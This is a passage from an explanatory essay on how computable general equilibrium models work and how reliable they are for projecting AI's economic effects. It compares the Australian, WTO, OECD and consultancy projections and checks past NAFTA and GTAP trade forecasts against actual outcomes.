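# How reliable are computable general equilibrium models for forecasting AI's economic effects?

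## How a computable general equilibrium model produces a number

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, also called an applied general equilibrium model, is a numerical model of all the markets in an economy. A computer solves it for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Governments have used these models for decades to estimate how a trade agreement or tax reform would affect output, wages and prices, and more recently economists have also used them to project the effects of artificial intelligence. The models are useful because they capture effects across markets. A tariff cut on steel, for example, changes carmakers' costs, steelworkers' wages and government revenue, and a study of the steel market alone would miss most of that.

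The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen built the first such model in 1960, covering 22 industries in Norway. Earlier economy-wide models, notably Wassily Leontief's input-output system, assumed that industries used inputs in fixed proportions. Johansen added firms that minimise costs, households that get the most they can from their budgets, and prices that balance supply and demand, according to *Johansen’s Contribution to CGE Modelling* (Dixon and Rimmer, 2010). In the late 1960s, without reference to Johansen, Herbert Scarf published an algorithm for computing equilibrium prices, which his students John Shoven and John Whalley applied to taxes and trade. By the 1980s the models dominated the analysis of trade policy, according to *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016). Thomas Hertel founded the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) at Purdue University in 1992, which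 gave trade economists a shared database and a standard model. Its network had more than 15,000 members by 2017, according to *The Standard GTAP Model, Version 7* (Corong, Hertel and colleagues, 2017).

In the July 2025 *Impact assessment* of the UK's trade agreement with India, government officials used a computable general equilibrium model to estimate that the agreement would permanently raise GDP by 0.13 per cent and real wages by 0.19 per cent. Modellers produce such figures in much the same way in every study. As Sue Wing explains in *Computable General Equilibrium Models and Their Use in Economy-Wide Policy Analysis*, they calibrate the model on a table of payments, solve it for an equilibrium, then introduce a tax or subsidy and compare the new equilibrium with the original.

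### The table and the equations

The table records who paid whom in one year, such as what carmakers paid steelmakers, what both paid in wages, what households spent on cars, and what the government collected. Economists call the full version a social accounting matrix. Every payment is also somebody's receipt, so the table has to balance, but published statistics rarely balance. In *Adjustments to the Data Set and Specification of Parameters*, Ballard, Fullerton and colleagues (1985) describe how they adjusted the data for a model of US tax policy with nineteen industries and twelve household groups. In their sources, employers paid $778 billion for labour in 1973, but households received $688 billion. They kept the employers' figure and raised every group's labour income by 13 per cent. They also had to assume that the US economy was in equilibrium in 1973, with no industry earning more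 than its costs, including a normal return to capital.

Equations then describe how each party behaves. Firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs for their chosen output, households divide their income among goods and saving, and nobody is large enough to influence a price. This behaviour changes the results a great deal. In Leontief's system, extra demand for one industry's product raises output at all its suppliers and their suppliers, whereas in Johansen's model an expanding industry has to draw workers and capital away from the others, so most of them shrink.

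According to Corong and colleagues, the standard GTAP model leaves out money, financial instruments, imperfect competition, increasing returns to scale and the process of adjustment, among other things. Specialised versions include some of these.

### Calibration on two numbers

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces one base year of data exactly. In *Social Accounting Matrices and Applied General Equilibrium Models*, Kehoe (1996) describes the aim as constructing "artificial people" who make the same transactions in the model as their counterparts do in the data.

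Suppose an economy makes a single good and, in its base year, pays 60 in wages and 40 to the owners of capital, for an output worth 100. The modeller needs to split these sums of money into prices and quantities. Ballard and colleagues do this by defining a unit of labour as the amount that earns one dollar after tax, and a unit of capital in the same way. Every base-year price then equals one, and the economy has 60 units of labour and 40 of capital.

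Next comes the production function, the equation that turns inputs into output. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. A high σ means that firms swap workers for machines readily when wages rise. Rutherford (1995), in *Constant Elasticity of Substitution Functions*, gives a version of the equation that makes calibration almost trivial. For this economy, with output Y, capital K and labour L, it is:

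Y = 100 × [0.4 × (K/40)^ρ + 0.6 × (L/60)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The shares 0.4 and 0.6 come from the table of payments. In the base year, K/40 and L/60 both equal one. Because one raised to any power is one, the bracket adds up to one and Y is 100 for any value of σ. The base-year wage also fits for any σ, because one more unit of labour adds one unit of output. (At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, and its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function, is used instead.) A single year of data therefore cannot show whether machines can replace workers easily or hardly at all.

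The difference appears when something changes. Suppose the capital stock grows from 40 to 60 while all 60 units of labour stay employed. The last column shows the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, which started at 60 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in output | Change in wage | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15.4% | +33.1% | 69% |
| 1 | +17.6% | +17.6% | 60% |
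| 2 | +18.8% | +9.0% | 55% |

All three versions reproduce the base year exactly. Their output figures are within four percentage points of each other, but the highest wage figure is more than three times the lowest. Not knowing σ is therefore tolerable when estimating output but not when estimating wages.

So the elasticity has to come from somewhere else. Ballard and colleagues took theirs from published statistical estimates, some of which conflicted, and used a value of one for industries where they found none. They would have had trouble estimating their own, because their model was far too large to estimate as one system, and if they had estimated it equation by equation, the pieces would no longer have added up to the base year. Calibration makes a model fit its base year, so an exact fit is no evidence that the model can predict anything. Dixon and Rimmer make this point about a well-known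 1978 model of South Korea. Its builders showed that it closely reproduced its base year, which confirmed that they had calibrated it correctly but did not test its predictive power.

Trade models need one more elasticity, the Armington elasticity, which is the elasticity of substitution between home-made and imported versions of the same good. Early modellers found that if they treated home-made and imported steel as identical, buyers would all switch to whichever was a penny cheaper, and a small tariff cut could wipe out an industry in the model. The economist Paul Armington proposed treating a German car and a Japanese car as different goods that substitute imperfectly for each other, and this approach entered CGE work in the 1970s through the Australian model ORANI. At an Armington elasticity of 5, a one per cent fall in the relative price of imports raises the ratio of imports to home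 goods by about 5 per cent.

In calibration, the share parameters absorb whatever the equations fail to explain. For example, people buy more from their own country than prices alone would explain, and Kehoe and colleagues note that standard models account for this entirely through tastes and production methods. If the real reason is a trade barrier that nobody measured, the model will still treat it as a preference when it is used to forecast.

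### The shock, the closure rule and the new prices

Johansen's model had 132 variables but only 86 equations, enough to solve for 86 of the variables, so he had to set the other 46 from outside the model. The choice of which variables to fix is called the closure rule, and modellers change it to suit the question. To estimate the effects of a tariff cut after about two years, users of ORANI fixed each industry's capital stock and let profit rates change. For the long run, they fixed profit rates and let capital stocks change. A user of the standard GTAP model might fix the wage in a short-run simulation and total employment in a long-run one. When total employment is fixed, no shock in the simulation can reduce it.

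The shock is a change in one or more of the values set outside the model. In trade studies, the changed value is usually a tariff, and sometimes a tax, a transport cost or an industry's productivity. In studies of AI, it is mostly productivity.

Suppose the shock is a lower tariff on steel. At the old prices, buyers now want more foreign steel, domestic mills want fewer workers, and carmakers, whose costs have fallen, want more workers. Some markets have a surplus and others a shortage. The computer searches for new prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market and each household's spending and saving still add up to its income. Only relative prices matter, because doubling every price and every income would leave all quantities unchanged. The modeller therefore fixes one price, called the numéraire, and measures the others against it. Corong and colleagues write that, as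 a result, their model "has nothing useful to say about price levels", so it can't be used to forecast inflation.

The published figure is the percentage difference between the new solution and the baseline, the path that the modeller assumes the economy would follow without the shock. In a comparative static model, such as standard GTAP, both are single equilibria, and the model contains nothing about the path between them. A steelworker who loses a job because of the shock is working somewhere else in the new equilibrium, but the model doesn't calculate how long the move took or what it cost. The date attached to the result is also a convention, because the model doesn't specify one. In a ministerial answer on the India agreement, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for International Trade*, the UK government explained that economists typically take the long run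 to mean about 15 years after implementation. Dynamic models instead solve for a sequence of years, carrying the capital stock forward from each year to the next. They can trace a path, but they need assumptions about every year on it.

### Forecasts and conditional answers

Most CGE results are conditional answers, not forecasts. To forecast output in 2035, an economist needs a view on population, energy prices, interest rates, wars and everything else that moves output between now and then. A conditional answer estimates only how much a particular change will add to output, and many of those influences affect both sides of the comparison about equally. The UK government's *Technical note of the preliminary economic impacts* (May 2025) says that its early estimates for the agreement with India "are not forecasts" and that they measure the agreement's effect against a world without it, with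 all else equal.

In practice, the model's estimate and the baseline projection get mixed. The 0.13 per cent gain from the India agreement became £4.8 billion a year because officials applied it to projected GDP for 2040, which is about £3.7 trillion as implied by the two figures. An error in that projection would change the amount in pounds but not the percentage. The model's baseline can affect the percentage too. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews British impact assessments, observed in July 2025 that the baseline did not include the recent rapid growth of India's economy and of its trade with the UK. A model that starts with too little trade will tend to underestimate the gain from freeing it.

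Dixon and Rimmer, whose group, then at Monash University in Australia, builds dynamic models, handle this by running the model twice. In the forecast run, they feed in the available official projections for output, trade and population, without regard to what causes what. In the policy run, they keep almost everything at its forecast value, change the tariff, and let the model calculate the effects. The difference between the runs is the conditional answer. Their example is a 2007 study of US import restraints by the US International Trade Commission. Its baseline had the textile, clothing and sugar industries shrinking fast by 2012 regardless of tariffs, which left fewer jobs for a tariff cut to destroy. The same cut would have looked more damaging if measured against the economy of 2007.

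Conditional forecasts are hard to check because we can't observe how the economy would have developed without the trade agreement. Forecasting AI's effects is harder still. A trade agreement includes a schedule of tariff cuts to use as the model's input, but for AI someone must first forecast the productivity gains before the model can estimate their effects.

### What would count as reliable

Modellers have good tests for catching their own mistakes, though a model can pass them all and still describe the world badly. GDP added up from incomes must equal GDP added up from spending. In a model without sticky prices, raising the numéraire by 10 per cent should raise every money value by 10 per cent and leave every quantity unchanged.

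A model could be called "reliable" in several senses when its projections are compared with actual outcomes. The weakest is that it gets the sign right, so that GDP rises when the model projects a rise. A stricter one is that it gets the size right, so that a projected 0.13 per cent does not turn out to be 1 per cent. A user may care more about whether the industries that gain most in the model also gain most in fact, or whether the total for the whole economy is right. A model can get the total right even when its results for individual industries are wrong, because the errors may cancel. It can also rank the industries well while getting every one of their changes wrong by half. A finance ministry planning its revenue needs the total, while an agency deciding which workers to retrain needs only the ranking.

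## What equilibrium models now project for AI

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, estimate that generative AI could raise Australia's GDP by 29.8 per cent over roughly two decades. They work at the Centre of Policy Studies, the Melbourne group that also produced ORANI and the dynamic models of Dixon and Rimmer (a different Dixon). Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the OECD have published smaller figures from their own equilibrium models. Part of the gap arises because the studies measure different quantities over different periods, so their figures are not directly comparable. The rest comes from differences in the models' inputs and in which variables each team lets its model determine.

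### From tasks to output

The simplest way to put AI into a CGE model is to raise each industry's productivity by some percentage. Lennox and Dixon instead use a task-based model, which treats each job as a set of tasks and covers 45 Australian industries and 97 occupations. A firm can have each task done by a worker alone, by a worker using AI ("augmented"), or by equipment running AI with no worker ("automated"), and it picks whichever is cheapest.

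Suppose an unaided worker costs $100 for a given amount of some task. Before any productivity gain from AI, the same amount costs $110 with a worker who uses $10 of AI services, and $120 with AI equipment. If AI makes the worker 1.5 times as productive on this task and the equipment 1.4 times, the costs fall to $73 (110 ÷ 1.5) and $86 (120 ÷ 1.4), so the firm buys AI for the worker. On another task, AI might raise output by only 5 per cent in both cases. The assisted worker would then cost $105 and the equipment $114, so the firm would keep the unaided worker.

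Nobody knows these multipliers for every task in 97 occupations. Lennox and Dixon therefore treat them as random draws from a probability distribution, the Fréchet, which allows for a few very large gains among many modest ones. In the model each occupation consists of infinitely many small tasks, so luck averages out, much as the share of heads settles at one half over enough coin tosses. The share of tasks that use AI is then just the probability that a draw is large enough to cover AI's cost. If there were only one way of using AI, that share would be:

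share of tasks using AI = 1 − exp[−(κ/c)^α]

Here c is the cost of the inputs with AI divided by the cost of the unaided worker. In the example, c is 1.1 for the assisted worker, so AI saves money only on tasks where the draw exceeds 1.1. The parameter κ sets the general size of the gains, and a lower α makes very large gains more common. Lennox and Dixon set α to 5.

Lennox and Dixon set κ for each occupation from exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could assist or do. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, publishes one score for augmentation and another for automation. The employment-weighted averages are 0.638 for augmentation and 0.383 for automation. Lennox and Dixon choose κ so that the share of tasks using AI would equal the score if AI services were free and AI could be used only in the way that score measures. The share falls once AI has a price.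 For an occupation with the average augmentation score, the formula gives a share of about 55 per cent if AI adds 5 per cent to the cost of labour, and about a third if it adds 20 per cent.

In the full model, augmentation and automation are alternatives for the same tasks. The agency's work suggests that tasks well suited to one are often well suited to the other, so Lennox and Dixon correlate the two draws. Because the cost comparison depends on wages and equipment prices, the model solves for the shares along with its other variables. If wages rise relative to equipment prices, firms automate more.

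The model represents AI as a bundle of goods and services that it already contains. Imported machinery makes up 35 per cent of AI's cost, computer services 30 per cent, internet and telecommunications 21 per cent, and electricity and other utilities the remaining 14 per cent. Heavier use of AI therefore raises demand for electricity and imports. Workers also respond, choosing qualifications and then occupations partly based on pay.

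The baseline is a projection of the Australian economy from 2019 to 2050 without generative AI, made with an older model from the same group. Lennox and Dixon hold total employment, the rate of return on capital and the ratio of the trade balance to GDP fixed. They also assume that foreign demand for every Australian export shifts up by 10 per cent as other countries adopt AI. Their model is comparative static, and the 20-year period is their own interpretation of how long the change would take. An increase of 29.8 per cent over 20 years averages 1.31 per cent a year.

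### What happens to Australia in the model

In the new equilibrium, firms augment 46.7 per cent of the tasks that workers once did alone and automate 9.1 per cent. Workers still do the other 44.2 per cent alone. Clerical and administrative jobs have the highest shares of automated tasks, while managers and professionals mostly work with AI.

About a third of the extra GDP, 10.1 percentage points, comes directly from tasks becoming more productive. Nearly all the rest, 19.7 points, comes from capital deepening, a rise in capital per worker. Firms buy equipment for the tasks they automate, and automating further tasks becomes worthwhile because wages have risen relative to equipment prices. Firms also use more buildings and vehicles as these become cheaper relative to equipment and AI services.

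Building this capital raises investment from 34.5 to 40.7 per cent of GDP, which leaves a smaller share for consumption. Real consumption rises by 16.2 per cent, little more than half as much as GDP. Lennox and Dixon use consumption as their measure of welfare, and it is a better guide to living standards than GDP.

The labour share falls from 60.0 to 52.4 per cent. Together with the rise in GDP, this implies that total pay grows by about 13 per cent and capital income by about 54 per cent, measured in the prices used for GDP. Most workers are better off in absolute terms.

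Employment shifts much less than tasks do. The move from unaided to augmented or automated work is equivalent to about two thirds of all work in the economy, but net movement between the eight broad groups of occupations amounts to only about 290,000 people, under 2 per cent of a workforce of 17.3 million. Clerical and administrative occupations lose 187,000 workers, professionals 78,000 and sales occupations 23,000. Technicians and tradespeople gain 124,000, and machine operators and drivers 75,000. Changes in individual occupations range from a 22 per cent fall among lower-skilled office workers to a 13 per cent rise among blue-collar workers. These modelled changes are moderate compared with Lennox and Dixon's benchmark, the decade to 2024, when seven of the 97 occupations shrank by more than 15 per cent and 21 grew by more than half.

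Real wages rise in nearly every occupation, with a slight fall for keyboard operators. The gains bear little relation to an occupation's initial pay. Inequality between occupations, measured by a Gini index that runs from zero (everyone earns the same) to one, rises slightly from 0.155 to 0.163. Lennox and Dixon note that the fall in the labour share probably matters more for how income is distributed.

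Mining does well even though AI can do little of a miner's work. It uses a lot of capital and sells abroad, so it benefits from cheap equipment and from the assumed rise in export demand. Education and health have many jobs exposed to AI, but demand for their output grows slowly, so some of their workers move to other industries. A study that looked only at exposure would have ranked education and health above mining.

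The GDP gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 per cent across the alternative runs that Lennox and Dixon report. None of the runs includes entirely new kinds of work or an AI that speeds up research. Lennox and Dixon write that even a modest speed-up in the production of ideas could eventually have much larger effects than those they calculate. They had no specific grant for the paper, but it extends their contract work for Jobs and Skills Australia, the agency whose exposure scores they use.

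### The WTO's model of world trade

In *Through the looking glass*, WTO economists Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) use a CGE model with many industries and several kinds of labour to study how AI would change trade and incomes across the world. Their results also appear in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*. They add an AI services industry, which trains and runs AI models. Other industries buy from it when they shift tasks from workers to AI, and in their projections it accounts for about 2 per cent of total output by 2040.

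Bekkers and colleagues use task data to estimate how many tasks move to AI in each industry, region and skill level, and enter the result into their model as an input, whereas in Lennox and Dixon's model costs determine the number. Bekkers and colleagues also have to supply the productivity gain that follows. They base its average size on the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, with a median estimate of 0.68.

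The remaining input is a fall in the cost of trading. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), a set of slides for a trade forum, reports that the modellers assume AI cuts translation costs by 25.5 per cent and logistics costs by 19.5 per cent. Both figures are expectations from a survey that the WTO ran with the International Chamber of Commerce in March 2025. It asked 158 businesses, fewer than half of which were using AI, how much AI could save them. Small firms expected much larger savings than large firms did. About half of the projected growth in trade depends on the assumed fall in trade costs.

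The model uses these inputs to calculate output, trade flows and the earnings of capital and of three skill groups. Bekkers and colleagues ran four scenarios, which differ in how far countries with poor digital infrastructure or little AI of their own catch up. World trade in 2040 is 34 to 37 per cent higher than it would be without AI. The slides give world GDP for three of the scenarios, and the gain ranges from 12.0 per cent if poorer countries fail to catch up to 13.2 per cent in the most favourable case. Catching up makes a much larger difference to the countries that do it. Exports from low-income economies grow by 24 per cent without catch-up and by 32 per cent in the most favourable scenario.

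The distribution of income shifts in the same direction as in Australia. Without catch-up, the real return to capital rises by 17.6 per cent, while wages rise by 7.2 per cent for low-skilled workers, 3.4 per cent for high-skilled workers and 2.8 per cent for medium-skilled workers. Low-skilled wages rise the most even though high-skilled workers have the largest productivity gains in this scenario, probably because AI takes over fewer of low-skilled workers' tasks and their labour becomes relatively scarce. Lennox and Dixon find much the same for tradespeople and machine operators.

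Much of the world total of 12 or 13 per cent seems to come from Aghion and Bunel's estimate rather than from the trade model. Their median of 0.68 points a year, compounded over 15 years, already gives 10.7 per cent. The comparison is loose, because their estimate is for the United States and the WTO's economists adjust it for each country and industry. The trade model has more effect on how the total is divided among countries, industries and kinds of worker.

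### The OECD's models

The OECD's economists build up the productivity gain from experiments in workplaces. In experiments on tasks such as coding and customer service, workers with AI got between 14 and 56 per cent more done. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, take 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise estimates, and calculate each industry's gain over ten years as:

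productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points, its productivity goes up by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 per cent.

The last of the three factors, the share of firms that adopt AI, is itself a forecast. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that about 4 per cent of firms in OECD countries now use AI intensively in their core business, and they assume that this share will follow the path of earlier technologies. Ten years after a user-friendly version of each technology appeared, electricity had reached 23 per cent of US firms and computers and the internet about 40 per cent, while mobile phones had reached 60 per cent of individuals. The central scenario assumes that AI will spread at the same pace as computers and the internet.

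For countries without comparable surveys, Filippucci and colleagues predict current use from digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation. This method puts intensive use in India at 0.04 per cent of firms. But several less formal surveys suggest that firms in India and China use AI about 50 per cent more than American firms, which would put India at about 9.3 per cent. The team calculates results for both cases but mostly discusses the higher one. The higher figure for India is more than 200 times the lower, and no equilibrium model can be used to determine which case is right.

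Filippucci and colleagues feed the industry gains into a model of 76 economies with 45 industries each, calibrated on trade and production data for 2019. Workers can move between industries, but capital stays where it is, and the proportion of people in work doesn't change. The model solves for prices, trade flows, the allocation of workers and real income per person. It doesn't solve for new investment, so they add that afterwards by multiplying the income gains by 1.5, a rule of thumb from the long-run relation between TFP and labour productivity.

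In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD countries over the next decade. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 if adoption is slow and AI's abilities stay close to those of 2023, and 0.2 to 1.2 if adoption is fast. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg, which have large finance and computing industries, are near the top, while Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Filippucci and colleagues caution against simply adding these gains to existing growth projections, which usually assume some technological progress already.

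They also use the model to test whether a country could forgo AI and rely on cheaper imports instead. In separate runs, one country at a time does without AI while every other country adopts it. The country that abstains pays less for its imports, but foreign competitors undercut its exports, and its income grows only modestly. In the central results, by contrast, gains from abroad make up as much as half of the total in Latin American and central and eastern European members. One could not answer this question from a list of exposed industries, because a country's import and export prices depend on what all the others do.

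The equilibrium model affects the total less in projections for the United States alone. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Their earlier OECD study, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. They use an equilibrium model in both studies to combine the industries' gains.

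Combining the industries' gains could in principle lower the total through the Baumol effect. If AI makes banking much cheaper but people want only a little more of it, workers move from banking into industries where productivity barely grows, and average productivity growth falls. In the newer study, the effect is small if either buyers switch readily between industries' products or workers and capital can move freely. The American total is then close to the sum of the industries' gains, and its accuracy depends almost entirely on the inputs.

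### Consultancies and models under construction

Consultancies, which also sell advice on adopting AI, have produced several economy-wide projections. EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* (August 2026) estimates that AI could raise Australian GDP by 2.6 to 3.2 per cent over a decade and create 36,000 to 44,000 jobs. Like Lennox and Dixon, EY estimates productivity gains by occupation and traces them through industries, investment and employment, but its annual gain is only about a fifth to a quarter of theirs. The two studies also disagree on the direction of some changes. For example, mining loses a few jobs in EY's results but gains workers in Lennox and Dixon's.

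EY's range is also much too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about AI. Its low and high scenarios assume productivity gains 10 per cent below and above the central estimate, Information Age reported. By comparison, Lennox and Dixon's highest result is two and a half times their lowest.

KPMG has studied generative AI with its own dynamic CGE model of the world economy. Erkan Erdem and Dileep Birur estimated in a 2025 dynamic CGE study that rapid adoption could raise US GDP by about $2.48 trillion by 2030, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). That would be about 8 per cent of a roughly $30 trillion economy within five years, a much faster gain than the WTO or the OECD projects.

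Equilibrium projections of AI's effects predate today's chatbots. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* used a dynamic model built on the GTAP database, with 57 industries and 140 countries. Its main projection, as reported in ITPro's *AI may eat jobs, but it'll boost GDP*, was that AI would make world GDP 14 per cent higher by 2030, with China gaining 26 per cent. PwC's figure is conditional, so GDP statistics for 2030 will not show directly whether it was right.

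Other teams are changing the models themselves. According to a UN session description, the World Bank is building AI into MANAGE, its dynamic CGE model, as a change in how firms produce rather than a simple rise in productivity. The research organisation Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) outside the CGE framework to model investment in computing power and the automation it makes possible.

### The projections on a common annual basis

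Much of the gap between Lennox and Dixon's 29.8 per cent for Australia and the OECD's 0.95 points for its leading countries comes from the units. The Australian figure is a cumulative gain in GDP, while the OECD figure is an annual gain in real income per person, which is closer to consumption than to GDP. Lennox and Dixon's gain in consumption works out at 0.75 per cent a year, well within the OECD's range.

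Their direct productivity gain is also unremarkable. The 10.1 points come to about 0.5 per cent a year over two decades, within the range of 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth?*. The studies differ in how much capital adds to that gain. In Lennox and Dixon's model, GDP rises by almost three times as much as the direct productivity gain. The OECD's rule of thumb is 1.5 times, and EY's figures imply about 1.3. With the OECD's multiplier, Lennox and Dixon's productivity gain would raise GDP by about 15 per cent instead of 29.8.

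Adoption explains some of the remaining difference. Lennox and Dixon compare their result with an earlier OECD estimate for Canada, the G7 economy they consider most like Australia's. In that estimate, AI adds 0.86 per cent a year to productivity over a decade, with adoption reaching 49 per cent by the end and never exceeding 80 per cent. They calculate that scaling up the estimate to remove the 80 per cent ceiling would raise it to about 1.1 per cent, fairly close to their own 1.31 per cent.

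Annual averages don't show when growth occurs. If adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, as the OECD assumes, a 20-year average covers years of rapid growth that a ten-year projection may miss. The annual figures below for Lennox and Dixon, Bekkers and colleagues, and EY are compound rates calculated from their totals. The OECD's figures are percentage-point contributions to annual growth, which are nearly the same as compound rates at this size.

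| Study | Quantity | Horizon | Total gain | Gain per year | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennox and Dixon | Australian GDP | About 20 years | 29.8% | 1.31% | Firms use AI wherever it is cheapest, with no delays or legal limits |
| Lennox and Dixon | Australian consumption | About 20 years | 16.2% | 0.75% | Same |
| Bekkers and colleagues | World GDP | 15 years, to 2040 | 12.0–13.2% | 0.76–0.83% | Modellers set the shift of tasks to AI; poorer countries catch up to varying degrees |
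| Filippucci and colleagues, trade model | Real income per person, OECD countries | 10 years | – | 0.1–0.95 points | AI spreads like computers and the internet |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US industries | US TFP | 10 years | – | Up to 0.9 points | Highest projection |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP | 10 years | – | 0.25–0.6 points | Range of likely adoption rates |
| EY | Australian GDP | 10 years, to 2036 | 2.6–3.2% | 0.26–0.32% | Central estimate of productivity gains, plus or minus 10% |

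## The view that the trade record disqualifies them

Nobody can yet check the AI projections against what happened, because most of the years they cover are still in the future. Economists also used CGE models to project the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and several later trade agreements, and trade statistics now cover the years that followed. Critics who have compared the projections with those statistics conclude that the models were badly wrong about both the growth of trade and its pattern across industries.

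Timothy Kehoe of the University of Minnesota, the best-known of these critics, builds such models himself. He has worked on them since the 1980s and wants to repair them. David Rosnick and Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, are more dismissive. They wrote when Congress expected to vote on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that one widely cited CGE study estimated would add 0.5 per cent to US GDP by 2030. In *Trade and Jobs*, Rosnick and Baker (2016) call it "very questionable whether these models can provide useful insight" into such an agreement.

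### The projections for NAFTA

NAFTA took effect in 1994 and brought average tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico close to zero by 2005. CGE models were the main tool for advising policymakers on the agreement. Kehoe and Kehoe, in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the results of four modelling teams. The teams projected that economic welfare would rise by 2 to 5 per cent of GDP in Mexico and by about 0.1 per cent in the United States, with no gain in Canada.

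Such figures are hard to check, because many other events affected GDP in those years. The evaluations therefore look at trade, mostly by industry. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, examined three of the most prominent NAFTA models and found that they "drastically underestimated" the agreement's effect on North American trade. The models also missed much of the difference between industries.

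One of the three was the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model, also known as the Michigan model. *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, by US International Trade Commission economists Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), compares the model's projections with the actual changes from 1989 to 2008. Relative to GDP, US exports grew by 39 per cent, against a projected 3 per cent. Canadian exports grew by 67 per cent against a projected 4, and Mexican exports by 120 per cent against 51. Some of that growth would have happened without NAFTA, so not all of the gap is the model's error, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to other events alone.

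Horacio Sobarzo's model of the Mexican economy, on which Kehoe had also worked, shows what went wrong with the industries. Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, set its predictions for Canadian and US exports to Mexico against the changes between 1989 and 2009, measured relative to Mexican GDP. These are seven of the 21 industries:

| Industry | Predicted change | Actual change |
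|---|---|---|
| Non-electrical machinery | +20.7% | +115.8% |
| Iron and steel | +17.7% | +92.0% |
| Wood | +11.7% | +2.9% |
| Metal products | +9.5% | +94.8% |
| Chemicals | −2.7% | +218.5% |
| Petroleum | −6.8% | −71.2% |
| Tobacco | −11.6% | +575.5% |

The model predicted a tenth of the actual growth in metal products. It predicted declines in nine industries, but eight of them grew. Tobacco, for which it predicted the steepest decline, grew the most.

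To score a whole set of predictions, Kehoe uses the weighted correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual changes across industries, with large industries counting for more. It is 1 if the two always rise together in a straight line, and 0 if the predictions give no guide to which industries grew more. For the Sobarzo model it is −0.12. The measure is lenient in one respect, since a model that predicted exactly a tenth of every industry's growth would score a perfect 1. Kehoe therefore also fits a line through the same data:

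actual change = a + b × predicted change

A perfect model would have a = 0 and b = 1. Sobarzo's has a = 104 and b = −0.77. So trade relative to GDP typically roughly doubled in industries where the model predicted no change, and it tended to grow less in industries where the model predicted more growth.

The other NAFTA models did little better. The correlations for models presented at a 1992 conference on NAFTA average about zero, Kehoe says in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, a write-up of the talk he gave with those slides.

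### The standard GTAP model on four later agreements

The NAFTA models date from around 1990, and a modeller could fairly object that data and estimates have improved since. In 2016, Kehoe and colleagues tested that objection by applying the standard GTAP model to four trade agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2008: US–Chile, US–Australia, China–Chile and China–New Zealand.

For each agreement, they divided the world into the two partners and the rest of the world. They calibrated the model on 2004 data with 57 industries, set all tariffs between the partners to zero, and left other tariffs unchanged. Then they compared the predicted change in each industry's exports with the actual change from 2002 to 2015, after dividing exports by the exporting country's GDP. They started the comparison in 2002 because firms often begin to adjust before an agreement takes effect.

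| Exports | Average tariff in 2002 | Correlation of prediction with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 4.5% | 0.27 |
| Australia to United States | 3.9% | −0.14 |
| United States to Chile | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Chile to United States | 2.8% | 0.03 |
| China to Chile | 7.0% | 0.14 |
| Chile to China | 11.7% | 0.04 |
| China to New Zealand | 4.1% | −0.36 |
| New Zealand to China | 11.7% | −0.09 |

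The eight correlations average almost exactly zero. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.05 and refers to six flows, which does not match its own table.)

Kehoe and colleagues removed two industries that would have distorted the comparison. Fracking had raised petroleum from 2 to 34 per cent of US exports to Chile, and a quota had held down Australian beef exports to the United States while mad cow disease pushed up the price. Many smaller disturbances must remain in the data, and the models' defenders object that a correlation of this kind mixes the agreement's effects with everything else that happened. But if larger events had obscured the effects of small tariff cuts, one would expect the model to do better where the cuts were larger, and it didn't. Chile and New Zealand both faced average Chinese tariffs of nearly 12 per cent, and the correlations for their exports to China are 0.04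 and −0.09.

Another weakness of the test is that the simulations leave out other trade agreements that many of these countries signed in the same years. Kehoe and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference, because adding other tariff changes barely improved the average result when they tested a newer model on NAFTA.

### A newer model on NAFTA

Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro published that newer model in 2015. Like any CGE model, it has many industries that buy from each other, but it takes its account of trade from a 2002 theory by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum. In that theory, each country is better at making some products than others, and buyers get each product from the cheapest source once trade costs are included. People buy so much from their own country because trade costs are high, whereas in the standard models they do so because they prefer domestic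 goods. Caliendo and Parro also estimated separately for each industry how strongly trade responds to costs.

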